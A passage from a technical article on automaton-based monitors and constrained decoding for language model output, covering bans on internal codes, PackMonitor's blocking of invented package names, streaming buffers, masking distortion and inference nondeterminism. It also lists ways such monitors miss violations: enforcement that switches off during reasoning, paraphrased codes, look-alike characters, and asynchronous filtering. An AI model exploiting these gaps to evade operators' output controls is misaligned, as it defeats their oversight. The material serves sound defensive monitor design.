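Restricting the splits can also change what the model writes. In an example from Koo and colleagues, a model can call one of two functions, and each call has two splits. The splits of foo(123) score 0.4 and 0.2, and those of bar(456) score 0.3 and 0.1. A simple constraint system might accept only tokens that line up with the units of the programming language. This would remove the splits that score 0.4 and 0.1, leaving bar(456) with the best score, although the model preferred foo(123).

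### Composition with a transducer

Koo and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, noticed that turning tokens back into text is itself a job for a finite state machine. A transducer is an automaton that writes symbols as well as reading them. Their detokenizing transducer reads tokens and writes characters. It is built as follows:

1. Create one root state, which is both the start and the end of every run.
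2. For each token, add a loop that leaves the root and returns to it, with one step per character. Each step writes its character.
3. Let the last step of the loop read the token. The earlier steps read nothing.
4. Merge loops that begin with the same characters, to save space.

The transducer for the example's six tokens has 12 steps, one for each character. It has seven states: the root, one intermediate state each for "K-", "-4" and "42", and three for "2 is".

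The next operation, composition, feeds the transducer's output into the character automaton. Each state of the combined machine pairs a transducer state with an automaton state, and both change whenever the transducer writes a character. Suppose the automaton is in q3 and the transducer is at the root. The loop for "2 is" first writes "2", which takes the automaton to q4. It then writes the space and the "i", and on the last step reads the token and writes the "s". The automaton is now in q4 and the transducer is back at the root. Removing the steps that read nothing leaves a single transition from q3 to q4 on the token "2 is", as in the table.

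Koo and colleagues prove that the resulting automaton accepts a sequence of tokens exactly when the text they spell matches the original pattern. The proof assumes that each token always stands for the same characters. The automaton can't accept matching texts that the vocabulary has no tokens to spell. For example, if the only tokens are the digits 0 to 9, an automaton built from a pattern for hexadecimal numbers accepts only those without letters. This doesn't weaken a ban, since the model can't write the missing texts anyway.

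Cognetta and Okazaki prove that if the character automaton is deterministic and as small as possible, composition produces a token automaton that is also deterministic. The whole construction then takes polynomial time, because it doesn't need a separate step to make the token automaton deterministic. That step can increase an automaton's size exponentially.

Separating the two parts is convenient because the transducer depends only on the vocabulary, so an engineer can build it once per model, and the K- automaton works unchanged with any vocabulary. A ban is awkward to represent because it permits almost everything. From each of the states q0 to q3, nearly every token leads to a permitted state, so each state has about as many outgoing transitions as the vocabulary has tokens. Koo and colleagues met the same problem with patterns such as "any character", and replaced these transitions with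 one label that stands for a ready-made list of tokens.

### A joint walk through the vocabulary

A more direct way to build the table is to try each token from each state. Willard and Louf did this in advance and stored the tokens that each state allows in an index. During generation, the program looks up the current state in the index, and the average lookup time doesn't grow with the size of the vocabulary.

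Arranging the vocabulary as a trie saves some of the work. Aho and Corasick's construction starts with the same kind of tree, but builds it from banned phrases instead of tokens. The program walks down the trie, advancing the automaton at each step, and records the automaton's state whenever it reaches the end of a token.

In the example, trying the six tokens separately takes 12 moves from each state. The trie has ten branches, because "K" and "K-" share one and "-" and "-4" share another. From q3 the program needs only six moves, because the first characters of "42" and "2 is" both lead to q4. No token that continues from either point in the trie can be permitted, so the program skips the remaining characters of both.

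*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a joint walk of this kind to stop coding assistants from recommending software packages that don't exist. Models tend to repeat the same invented names, so an attacker can register one and fill the package with malicious code. The set of real names is finite, so an automaton can recognise it. PackMonitor's automaton recognises the 706,618 names that PyPI, the main index of Python packages, listed at the time.

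PackMonitor has two parts. A parser follows the whole answer and recognises when the model is writing a package name after the command "pip install" in a block of code. The second part acts only then, walking the trie and the automaton together from the current state and masking every token that fits no listed name. It allows a space or a new line only when the name so far is complete. PackMonitor enforces a list of permitted names, whereas the K- rule forbids certain strings, but both translate characters to tokens in the same way.

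Liu and colleagues tested five models with between 6.7 and 8 billion parameters. For each one, another model wrote prompts intended to provoke invented package names, over 1,000 rounds. The monitor reduced the share of recommended packages that didn't exist from between 3.3 and 8.4 per cent to zero. On a second set of tasks, it reduced the rates for two of the models from 16.1 and 26.3 per cent to zero, whereas retraining had reduced them to 2.7 and 10.3 per cent.

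The construction guarantees a zero, so these tests mainly show that the program works as designed. The guarantee covers only "pip install" commands in chat answers, not the files in which programmers list packages. It also depends on the list, because PackMonitor would treat an invented name as a real package if an attacker had registered it before the list was drawn up.

Answers took between 1.07 and 1.28 times as long with the monitor switched on. Liu and colleagues report a maximum increase of about 0.2 seconds, but their measurements show an increase of 0.58 seconds for the model CodeLlama, from 2.43 to 3.01 seconds. CodeLlama also recommended one and a half times as many packages with the monitor on, so longer answers may explain some of the extra time.

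Most of the potential delay comes from building the automaton, which takes 4.4 seconds for about 700,000 names. Loading a stored copy takes 0.08 seconds. When the program rebuilt the automaton for every request, answers took between 2.8 and 6.2 times as long as without a monitor.

### Table size and speed

Once the table exists, the monitor needs one lookup per token. The table has one entry for each pair of state and token, so five states and 100,000 tokens give 500,000 entries. Each entry holds a state number, which fits in one byte, so the table takes half a megabyte. The automaton for web page colour codes, with its 1,309 states, would need 131 million entries. A full table for PackMonitor's list would be far too large, which is a good reason to walk the trie during generation and only from the current state.

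Many columns of the K- table are identical. A token's effect depends on whether it contains a complete code, whether it begins with something that could continue one, and which partial code it ends in, if any. These combinations give at most 20 different columns, whatever the vocabulary. A program can therefore store a small table of 100 entries and a list that assigns each of the 100,000 tokens to one of 20 groups. For masking, it can prepare one list of permitted tokens for each of the five states. At one bit per token, the five lists take about 63 kilobytes.

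Published speed figures mostly concern harder tasks, in which an engine forces the output into a data format such as JSON or into a programming language. These need grammars with nested brackets, so the engine keeps a stack of unfinished units as well as a state. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, measured how long several engines take to work out the permitted tokens at each step. Their own method is PSC. The times are in microseconds, for Llama 3 and for Gemma 3, whose vocabulary is about twice as large:

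| Engine | JSON, Llama 3 | JSON, Gemma 3 | Java, Llama 3 | Java, Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 26,258 | 54,164 | 309,514 | 649,321 |
| GreatGramma | 8,556 | 25,717 | 21,403 | 43,219 |
| LLGuidance | 73 | 72 | 1,352 | 1,803 |
| PSC | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

PSC is fast because it computes the permitted tokens in advance. For each token, it builds a finite automaton that reads the stack and determines whether the token may come next. It then merges these automata into one, which sorts every possible stack into a finite number of classes, each with its own list of permitted tokens. This preparation takes half a minute to a minute for a JSON format, about eight minutes for Java and up to 80 minutes for SQL. The K- rule has no stack, so its five states are already the classes.

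*XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine for assistants that call external tools. The permitted format changes from one request to the next, which leaves no time for long preparation. The engine prepares a format in about 10 milliseconds, while its predecessor, XGrammar, needs more than 1,000. In complete runs, generation with the engine was at most 6 per cent slower than generation without constraints.

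The two papers report different results for the rival engines. In *XGrammar-2*, LLGuidance takes from about 250 to more than 1,000 microseconds per token, and XGrammar performs well once its preparation is done. The papers use different formats, hardware and software versions, and each reports that its own engine is the fastest, so the rankings are less reliable than the general finding that a good engine adds little to the time the model takes. On the hardest grammars, the slowdown may still be noticeable. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression*, shrink the set of tokens that an engine has to search. This makes generation up to 75 times faster, but generation still takes about 1.2 to 2 times as long as it does without constraints.

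By 2024, automata without a stack added very little overhead. Koo and colleagues' system took a few microseconds per token. It compiled a JSON format in a few milliseconds, while Willard and Louf's program, Outlines, took tens of seconds on the same format. Koo and colleagues first tried to measure the overhead per token by timing a model with and without constraints, but the model's running time varied so much more than the overhead that the difference was often negative.

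One component of *XGrammar-2* closely resembles a K- monitor. While the model writes ordinary text, an Aho-Corasick automaton scans for tags that mark the start of a tool call, and the engine enforces a strict format only after a tag appears. For 100 tags with 2,000 characters in total, this automaton has 952 states.

### Bytes and look-alike characters

Most current tokenizers work on bytes. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, basic English letters, digits and punctuation marks take one byte each, and other characters take two to four. A token may end in the middle of one of these longer characters. A program that converts each token to text separately then produces meaningless fragments instead of the character.

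In their work on PSC, Li and colleagues traced some of the errors in their tests to the component that read the text, which they had taken from GreatGramma. It treated every character as lying within a single token, and so it rejected valid output. In a monitor that enforces a ban, the same mistake could let forbidden text through.

Defining the automaton over bytes solves this. Nothing changes for the K- rule, because "K", the hyphen and the digits are single bytes, and UTF-8 never uses those bytes as parts of other characters. If the company also wants to catch codes written with a non-breaking hyphen, which looks the same on the screen, the automaton needs two new states between q1 and q2, because that hyphen is three bytes (E2, 80 and 91 in hexadecimal). One state is for "K" followed by E2, and the other is for "K" followed by E2 and 80. The en dash has the bytes E2, 80 and 93, so it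 can share both states, and the automaton has seven states in total.

Unicode, the standard list of characters, contains many more such variants. It includes full-width forms of "K" and the digits for East Asian text, a separate sign for the unit kelvin, and a Cyrillic letter that looks just like "K". Normalization, a standard procedure for replacing variants with a common form, solves part of the problem. Its broadest general form, NFKC, turns the full-width characters and the kelvin sign into ordinary ones. It doesn't change the Cyrillic letter, the en dash, or an invisible zero-width space between "K-" and "42", and it turns the non-breaking hyphen into a different hyphen from the one on the keyboard.

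Normalization can delay the verdict as well. An accent may follow its letter as a separate character, so a program that normalizes a stream usually holds back each character until the next one arrives. The monitor would then receive the final "2" in "K-42" one character late. Putting the variants into the automaton's table is simpler, so that the column for "K" also covers the full-width letter, the kelvin sign and the Cyrillic letter. Whoever writes the rule has to list the variants, but the automaton still detects a code at its last digit.

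### Special tokens

A vocabulary also contains special tokens that stand for no visible text, such as the end-of-sequence token or the markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next. Each needs its own column in the table. A marker that the reader never sees should leave the state unchanged. If the model writes "K-", such a marker and then "42", the reader sees a complete code. The monitor can easily miss this code, because software often gives a special token a written name. If the monitor reads that name as text, the automaton returns from q2 to q0. A marker that starts a separate message should instead return the automaton to q0.

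When the rule describes wanted output, the end-of-sequence token needs a different test from other tokens. In *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026), an ordinary token is permitted if some continuation would complete a valid text, but the end-of-sequence token is permitted only if the text is already valid. For the K- rule, both tests give the same result, because a text may end in any of the states q0 to q3.

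### Rollback in speculative decoding

Many systems speed up generation with speculative decoding. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together and keeps only those before the first one it rejects. A monitor that has already read the whole draft must return to the state it was in after the last accepted token. Suppose the draft is "K-", "42" and the large model replaces "42" with "9". The correct state after "K-9" is q3, but a monitor that doesn't go back remains in q4 and reports a violation for the rest of the answer.

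Koo and colleagues solve this by keeping the whole history of states, which for a finite automaton means storing one small number per drafted token. They add that the mask must also apply to the large model, because its replacement token might otherwise be forbidden. A monitor that doesn't mask can do without the history if it reads tokens only after the large model has accepted them.

### Enforcement that switches off

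Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an engine may suspend its constraints during that reasoning. Modular's software for running models does this with a component called *GrammarEnforcementState*. When reasoning is on, the component treats the output as starting inside the reasoning section and enforces nothing until it finds the closing marker. Enforcement also stays off until a tool call begins if the model may choose whether to call a tool and the request sets no other format.

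This makes sense for JSON, because reasoning is not supposed to be JSON. But if an operator used such an engine to enforce the K- rule, the model could still print K-42 in its reasoning, and anyone who can read the reasoning or the logs would see the code. If the model never wrote the closing marker, the rule would never apply. Modular's component also looks for markers as sequences of tokens, so if a marker consists of ordinary text, the component could miss it when the same text is split into different tokens. An operator who wants the rule to cover everything has to run the monitor separately on the full token stream.

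## What the monitor does at a violation

The monitor detects a violation when the K- automaton enters q4. If every character must pass through the monitor before reaching the screen, it can prevent the violation by withholding the last digit. If the monitor only reads a copy of a stream already on its way to the screen, it can raise an alarm or cut off the rest of the answer, but the reader will already have the code.

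### Actions a monitor can only observe

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, divides a system's actions into controllable ones, which a monitor can prevent by halting the system, and only-observable ones, such as a clock tick, which it can see but not prevent.

They compare two policies. The first forbids any login for three time units after a failure. The monitor can enforce this policy because it can refuse the login, even though it can't prevent the failure or the passage of time. The second requires the system to deliver within three time units of a request. Like Schneider's maximum waiting time, this is a safety property that no such monitor can enforce, because a clock tick violates it and the monitor can't prevent clock ticks.

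In general, such a monitor can enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold:

- Every forbidden sequence has a bad prefix that ends in a controllable action.
- A program can decide whether a finite sequence is the beginning of a permitted one.
- The empty sequence is permitted.

If every action is controllable, the first condition is the definition of a safety property. For a DFA with an absorbing prohibited state, the condition requires that no action that the monitor can only observe leads from a permitted state to the prohibited one. In the K- automaton, the only move into the prohibited state is a digit read in q3, so the condition holds only if the monitor can stop that digit.

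The monitor controls what the assistant writes but can't stop what a user types. It can therefore enforce a rule that the assistant must not quote a price once the user has named a competitor, but not a rule that no code may appear anywhere in a conversation, because the user can type one.

A monitor cannot take back text that a reader has already seen. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock lets its customers choose whether the filter scans text before the reader sees it. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default synchronous mode holds chunks of an answer until the filter has scanned them. The asynchronous mode sends each chunk immediately and scans it in the background. This adds no delay, but the reader may see forbidden text, and the filter can block only the chunks that follow.

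### How much text to hold back

The monitor can keep complete codes from the reader by blocking only the second digit. The reader still sees "K-4", which narrows a hundred possible codes to ten. If no part of a code may leak, the monitor must hold back any ending of the text that could be the start of a code. The automaton's state determines how many characters to hold back: none in q0, one in q1, two in q2 and three in q3.

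| Character | K | - | 9 | space | o | r | space | K | - | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State afterwards | q1 | q2 | q3 | q0 | q0 | q0 | q0 | q1 | q2 | q3 | q4 |
| Characters held back | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | all |
| Released | | | | "K-9 " | "o" | "r" | " " | | | | |

The reader receives "K-9 or " but no part of "K-42". A two-character buffer would be too small, because the monitor would have to release the "K" of "K-4" before the next character showed whether there was a second digit. If a new "K" interrupts a possible code, as in "K-4K", the monitor releases "K-4" and holds the new "K". When the model draws its end-of-sequence token, the monitor releases whatever it holds, because that text can no longer become a code.

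vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, has a simpler buffer for its stop strings, which end an answer when they appear. If the operator wants to keep these strings out of the streamed text, the program holds back one character fewer than the longest of them. For the hundred codes, which have four characters each, that makes three. The difference is that vLLM sets this number in advance from the list of strings, while the automaton holds text back only after a "K".

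The delay is small either way. In the worst case "K", "-" and "4" arrive as separate tokens, and the "K" waits for three more tokens. At 50 tokens a second, that takes 60 milliseconds.

Some patterns can match text of any length, so the buffer needs a limit. Drupal's *Sensitive Content Stream Filter*, a component for websites, buffers everything from a start marker such as "[INTERNAL]" to the matching stop marker and replaces it with a message. If the stop marker hasn't appeared after 8,192 bytes, the filter emits the message and resets the buffer. It also emits the message if the stream ends before the stop marker arrives.

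### Stopping, dropping and inserting

Schneider's monitors can only halt a program. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker) instead treats a monitor as a stream rewriter, which reads the actions a program attempts and outputs the actions that take effect. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) defines four kinds of monitor, all of which have states and a transition function δ.

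- A **truncation automaton** outputs each action for which δ gives a next state. At the first action for which δ gives none, it halts the program.
- A **suppression automaton** can also drop single actions and carry on. A second function, ω, marks each action in each state with + for output or − for drop.
- An **insertion automaton** can halt the program or add actions of its own. A function γ gives, for certain states and next actions, a finite sequence to output first.
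- An **edit automaton** can do all of these things.

For the text "Use K-42 now", they might produce the following:

| Automaton | Output |
|---|---|
| Truncation | Use K-4 |
| Suppression | Use K-4 now |
| Insertion | Use K-4 [answer stopped] |
| Edit | Use [code removed] now |

Only the edit automaton removes the whole code without changing harmless text, because it can drop "K-4" provisionally and put it back if no second digit follows. A suppression automaton can't restore what it has dropped.

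A monitor that continues after a violation has to track its own output as well as the model's text. If the model writes "K-425" and a suppression automaton drops the "2" but treats the "5" as the start of fresh text, the reader sees "K-45", another forbidden code. To prevent this, the automaton must stay in q3, the state that matches the output "K-4", and drop the "5" too. A run on the model's unedited text stays in q4 permanently, and a log should record that.

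Ligatti and colleagues judge enforcement by soundness, which requires that the output always obeys the rule, and transparency, which requires that the automaton preserves the meaning of permitted sequences. **Conservative enforcement** requires only soundness. An automaton that never outputs anything enforces every rule conservatively, since the theory assumes that the empty sequence is always permitted. **Precise enforcement** requires soundness and also that the automaton output each action of a permitted sequence unchanged before it considers the next.

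A truncation automaton that stops only the second digit enforces the K- rule precisely. But the rule is stricter than the company's aim of protecting its internal codes, because it also stops "K-12 schools". Bauer and colleagues call this conservative enforcement of the weaker policy, which here is to protect the codes.

If programs may attempt any sequence of actions, all four kinds of automaton can precisely enforce exactly the safety properties, so being able to drop or insert actions adds no power. If a forbidden sequence can continue into a permitted one, the automaton must alter the forbidden sequence in case the program stops there, and it can then no longer output the permitted sequence in lockstep with the program.

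The extra powers matter once the definition allows delay. **Effective enforcement** requires only that the output for a permitted sequence be equivalent to the input. The three-character buffer qualifies because it outputs permitted texts unchanged after a slight delay. Ligatti and colleagues prove that some edit automaton can effectively enforce any property that a program can test on a finished sequence. The automaton holds everything back until the sequence so far obeys the rule, then outputs what it holds. If the rule were that every answer must end with "This is not legal advice.", the reader would see nothing until the disclaimer arrived, and would get an empty answer if it never did.

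Bauer and colleagues point out that an insertion automaton can do better if every sequence ends with a special stop symbol, such as the end-of-sequence token. The monitor streams the answer without delay. If the model draws that token before writing the disclaimer, the monitor inserts the disclaimer and then lets the answer end. This enforces the rule precisely, although the rule isn't a safety property for unfinished text.

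A monitor can insert only text that it can produce. Bauer and colleagues give the example of two parties who must exchange signed documents. If a signature is missing, a monitor without the private key can't supply it. Similarly, a monitor can insert the word "Answer:" but can't produce the answer that should follow it.

Commercial filters offer similar choices. AWS lets Bedrock customers define sensitive information with regular expressions and choose between blocking, which rejects the content, and masking, which replaces the sensitive part with a tag such as [NAME-1]. In the terms used here, masking is substitution by an edit automaton. AWS doesn't support it in asynchronous mode, where the text has already been sent.

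The four automata rewrite a sequence that the program would have produced anyway. Masking tokens instead acts before the model samples, so the model draws another token and continues from there, producing a different sequence.

### How masking changes what the model says

In the earlier example with the text "Use K-", the model gave "42" a probability of 67 per cent, "rations" 24 per cent and "9" 9 per cent. When the monitor masks "42", "rations" rises to 73 per cent and "9" to 27 per cent, so the model will probably write "Use K-rations", a fluent sentence about army food. Masking enforces the rule, but the reader sees no sign of it on the screen.

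Masking preserves the proportions between permitted tokens within a single step, but generally not between permitted sequences over several steps. Suppose an answer begins with "a" (probability 0.9) or "b" (0.1), and that 99 per cent of continuations are prohibited after "a" and none after "b". Both tokens are permitted at the first step, so masking leaves their probabilities unchanged and affects only later tokens.

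The natural standard for comparison is the model's distribution restricted to permitted texts, which can be approximated by sampling many answers and discarding the forbidden ones. Permitted answers that begin with a have a total probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and those that begin with b have 0.1. The share of permitted answers that begin with a is therefore 0.009 / 0.109, or about 8 per cent.

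| First token | Unconstrained model | Masking at each step | Restricted to permitted texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 90% | 90% | 8% |
| b | 10% | 10% | 92% |

In symbols, let P(y) be the model's probability for a permitted text y, and let Zₜ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t on the way to y. Then

masking: P(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

restriction: P(y) / Z

where Z is the probability that a whole text is permitted. Restriction divides every text by the same number, so a text that was twice as likely as another stays twice as likely. Masking divides by a product that depends on the path. It is 0.01 for texts that begin with a and 1 for those that begin with b.

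*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that sampling from the restricted distribution token by token requires weighting each candidate by the probability that the model goes on to complete a permitted text. In the example, the weights are 0.01 for a and 1 for b. An automaton can't supply these weights because it shows only whether a permitted continuation exists, not how likely the model is to write one.

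*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures the distortion at each step. The less probability the model gives to the permitted tokens, the larger the distortion at that step, and these distortions add up over the text. A ban such as the K- rule removes almost no probability at most steps, so most of its distortion occurs at the few places where the model was about to write a code. A strict data format can restrict the model at nearly every token.

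Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, found the a-and-b pattern in real code completion. A programmer using version 2.0 of the software library PyTorch wants the rank of a matrix. The model gives a probability of 57.44 per cent to the function matrix_rank, which that version no longer has, and 19.21 per cent to the correct function, linalg.matrix_rank. Masking can't exclude the token "matrix" at the start, because other valid names begin with it. After "matrix_", the model gives 99.59 per cent to "rank", but masking forbids that token, so the name has to continue differently. This raises the probability of matrix_power, which computes something different, from 0.20 to 57.70 per cent, while the correct function rises only to 20.12 per cent.

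Even here, masking can't have made the correct answer less likely, because each Zₜ is at most 1, so dividing by their product never lowers the probability of a permitted text. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, use this argument against the common view that constraints make models reason worse. They tested eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. When the prompt and the expected format were the same with and without masking, accuracy with masking was the same or up to 17.4 per cent higher. They attribute most of the losses in earlier studies to differences in prompts and formats.

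Their proof assumes that the constraint permits the correct answer and that the model's reasoning stays the same. A ban can violate the first assumption. If a parent asks which schools run from kindergarten to twelfth grade, the natural answer contains "K-12", and masking might turn it into "K-1 schools". Applying the mask to the reasoning as well violates the second assumption, and Nguyen and colleagues show that masking can then raise or lower accuracy.

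Masking also doesn't change the text that leads up to a forbidden word. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ban on "malaria". In the restricted distribution, the opening of a sentence about mosquitoes raising the risk of something becomes less likely, because such sentences often end in "malaria". With masking, the model is as likely as before to write that opening, and then it has to name another risk.

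The model may also find another way to say the same thing. *Don't Say It!* (2026) studies models playing Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using certain related words. Its static mask covers all tokens that share a stem with a forbidden word, which forces the model to use synonyms and paraphrases. Taboo players are supposed to do this, but a company that wants to keep its codes secret would not want the model to write "K-forty-two", which the K- rule permits.

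### What training cannot guarantee

Retraining the model to avoid both the codes and the distortion can make a code rare, but not impossible. Kim and colleagues also prove a more general limit. They assume that P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Under this assumption, for some model and some easily checked rule, no efficient token-by-token model has the restricted distribution. The proof uses a model that writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a rule that permits only correct solutions. An efficient model with the restricted distribution would give a puzzle a positive probability only if it had a solution, so its probabilities could be used to tell which puzzles are solvable.

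The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not whether a simple ban is one of them. For older statistical models that use only the last few words, a program can compute the restricted distribution by combining the model with the automaton. Kim and colleagues know of no such method for neural models, even when the rule bans a single word.

Unlike training, sampling can guarantee that the output contains nothing forbidden. In rejection sampling, the program lets the model write a whole answer, checks it, and starts again if it is forbidden. The accepted answers follow the restricted distribution exactly, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that nothing limits the number of attempts. If one answer in a thousand contains a forbidden code, the program needs 1.001 attempts on average. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) considers rules that a model may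 break at any token. If the model breaks the rule with probability p at each of d tokens, the program needs about 1/(1 − p)^d attempts on average, or about 152 when p is 1 per cent and d is 500.

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) reduces the waste by recording each prefix that has proved invalid and subtracting its probability from later draws. The model then never generates the same invalid prefix twice, and the samples still follow the restricted distribution.

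Kim and colleagues' method, GUARD, trains a model to approximate the restricted distribution and then applies rejection sampling to its output, which guarantees that every accepted text complies. In one test, Google's Gemma-2B had to write 30 tokens that included the string "amazing". The original model succeeded in about 0.23 per cent of attempts and the trained model in 41.6 per cent.

The faster method is somewhat less accurate because the texts it accepts follow the trained model's proportions rather than the original model's, but the loss was small in the experiments. Prompting the model to use the word "amazing" also produced many acceptable texts, but they were less varied and tended to use the word near the beginning. Extra training is unnecessary when the monitor bans something rare, as most bans do, rather than requiring it as these tests did, because most of the original model's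 texts already pass.

### Dead ends and backtracking

Masking can also leave the model with no token to draw. In *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026) asked GPT-2 for a number between 0 and 1, written as "0." followed by digits. At each step, their program kept only the 200 most probable tokens, a common setting called top-k, and then masked those that didn't fit the format. If the first digit after the point was from 1 to 5, the only token left was the one that ends the text, and generation finished normally. If it was 0, 6, 7, 8 or 9, no token was left and generation could not continue, which happened with a probability of about 0.434.

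Their repair, a procedure called safegen, works as follows:

1. Draw the next token from those that are still permitted.
2. If no token is left, delete the last one, record that it is forbidden after the text before it, and draw again from there.
3. If no token is left even at the very beginning, report failure.

The program keeps the record between runs. As the record grows, the probability that a new run hits a dead end tends to zero. Iturbide and colleagues prove that removing dead ends this way preserves the set of texts the model can produce, but not their probabilities. In the example with a and b, if the prohibited 99 per cent after a were dead ends, the program would retry after a until it found a permitted continuation, so it would still begin 90 per cent of answers with a.

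The K- automaton has no dead ends of its own, because almost any token is permitted in q0 to q3, but top-k sampling can create one. If the program keeps only the 20 most probable tokens after "K-" and they are all two-digit numbers, the mask removes every one. Applying the mask first avoids this, because the program then chooses its 20 tokens from the permitted ones.

Backtracking can also correct the distortion, if the program goes back far enough and with the right probability. When "rank" turns out to be forbidden after "matrix_", Li and colleagues' AdapTrack recalculates the probability of "matrix", which falls from 60.46 to 0.55 per cent. It then keeps "matrix" with a probability of about 0.9 per cent and otherwise returns to the start and picks another token. The distortion is modest on average but severe in particular places, since AdapTrack improved on the results of masking by up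 to 361 per cent on a set of tasks built to provoke the problem, by up to 39 per cent on similar real code, and by less than 8 per cent on two general programming benchmarks.

Other systems backtrack only after a complete violation appears. The second method in *Don't Say It!* returns to the first token of the forbidden word, masks that token at that position and continues. For the K- rule, this avoids a blanket ban on the token "K-", which would also prevent "K-9 unit". One mask may not be enough, because the model can generate the same code again as "K", "-", "42". The monitor then detects the code again and masks "K" as well.

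*Antislop* (2025) uses a similar method against clichéd phrases, but it only lowers the probability of the phrase's first token. If the model draws that token again, the phrase is let through. This is acceptable for clichés, but not for a secret that must never appear in the text.

Backtracking only works on text that the reader hasn't seen yet. The three-character buffer is enough to return to the "K" of a code. AdapTrack may have to go back further, so it needs a longer buffer, which delays the text more.

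### Choosing a response

| Response | Delay | Lost text | Change of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | none | none | none, but the reader sees the code |
| Stop | up to 3 characters | the rest of the answer | an unfinished answer may mislead |
| Replace the code | up to 3 characters | the code | a visible gap |
| Mask | none | none visible | possibly large and invisible |
| Backtrack | the length of the buffer | the deleted draft | depends on the method |
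| Redraw the whole answer | at least the whole answer | the rejected drafts | none beyond the rule itself |

For a chat assistant that must hide internal codes, replacement is usually the best choice, because a reader who sees "[code removed] schools" can guess what happened and complain, whereas "K-1 schools" would misinform them. Stopping is better when a violation casts doubt on the rest of the answer, for example because someone may have tricked the assistant into listing the whole file.

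If another program acts on the output, leaving a gap in it or ending it early can be dangerous. For example, cutting off a command to delete all files older than a year can turn it into a command to delete all files. The monitor should hold such a command until it is complete, then release or reject the whole command. Redrawing suits output that nobody is watching live, if violations are rare enough to keep the number of attempts low.

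Masking is most useful for required formats, where a missing bracket makes the output unusable and the correct answer already fits the format. An operator who uses masking to enforce a ban should record how much probability the mask removes at each step. Otherwise the log will show no violations, even if the model would have printed K-42 in every answer without the mask.

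## What a deterministic verdict guarantees

The word "deterministic" can describe at least four properties of a monitor:

- It is repeatable if the same text always gets the same verdict.
- Its boundary is written if a person has set down exactly which texts it forbids, rather than leaving a model to learn this from examples.
- It is exact if it reports a violation whenever the text breaks the written rule, and at no other time.
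- It is continuous if it checks every beginning of the text and not only the finished answer.

The K- monitor has all four properties. A program that searches each finished answer for the pattern K-[0-9][0-9] has a written boundary and is repeatable and exact, but it isn't continuous, so someone reading the stream may see K-42 before the search begins. A trained classifier with fixed weights may have only one of the four properties, repeatability.

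*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) uses such a classifier, Detoxify, in its rule against toxic language, which forbids any text that Detoxify scores above 0.5. The paper calls Detoxify deterministic because it computes its score in a single pass through a neural network. The rule states the threshold, but Detoxify's training determines which texts exceed it, so nobody can tell from the rule alone whether it forbids a given sentence. The verdict is exact only in that it always agrees with Detoxify, even when Detoxify misjudges a sentence.

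A classifier can monitor text continuously if a program runs it after every token, as Suresh and colleagues do. But its score may fall again as the text goes on, so they have to treat the first score above 0.5 as final. The K- automaton doesn't need this rule, because later text can't remove a code.

### Why neural inference can vary from run to run

Even repeatability is harder for a neural network than for an automaton. Computers store most fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

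A language model adds up thousands of numbers to compute each token's score. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software chooses the order of the additions to suit the size of the batch. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, the difference can decide which one ranks first, and all the later text depends on that choice.

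*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a server's computation can be deterministic for a given batch of requests and still depend on which batch a request lands in. A user controls only one request in the batch, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that outputs vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. It shows that a graphics processor can repeat the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times with identical results.

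Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab used routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, they increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted the same approach.

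Classifiers also vary, though less often, because they make one decision instead of a long chain. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers and ran each under many conditions. The scores agreed to the last bit under identical conditions. When only the batch size changed, no labels changed if the classifiers computed with 32-bit numbers. With a common 16-bit format, which keeps fewer digits, the predicted probabilities moved by up to 56.7 percentage points, and labels changed mainly where the two leading classes were nearly tied.

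Padding, the filler tokens that bring all the texts in a batch to the same length, had a larger effect and changed about 10 per cent of labels. In the affected classifiers, the filler came before the text and shifted the position number of every real token, so the classifier effectively received a different input. Numbering only the real tokens removed the effect.

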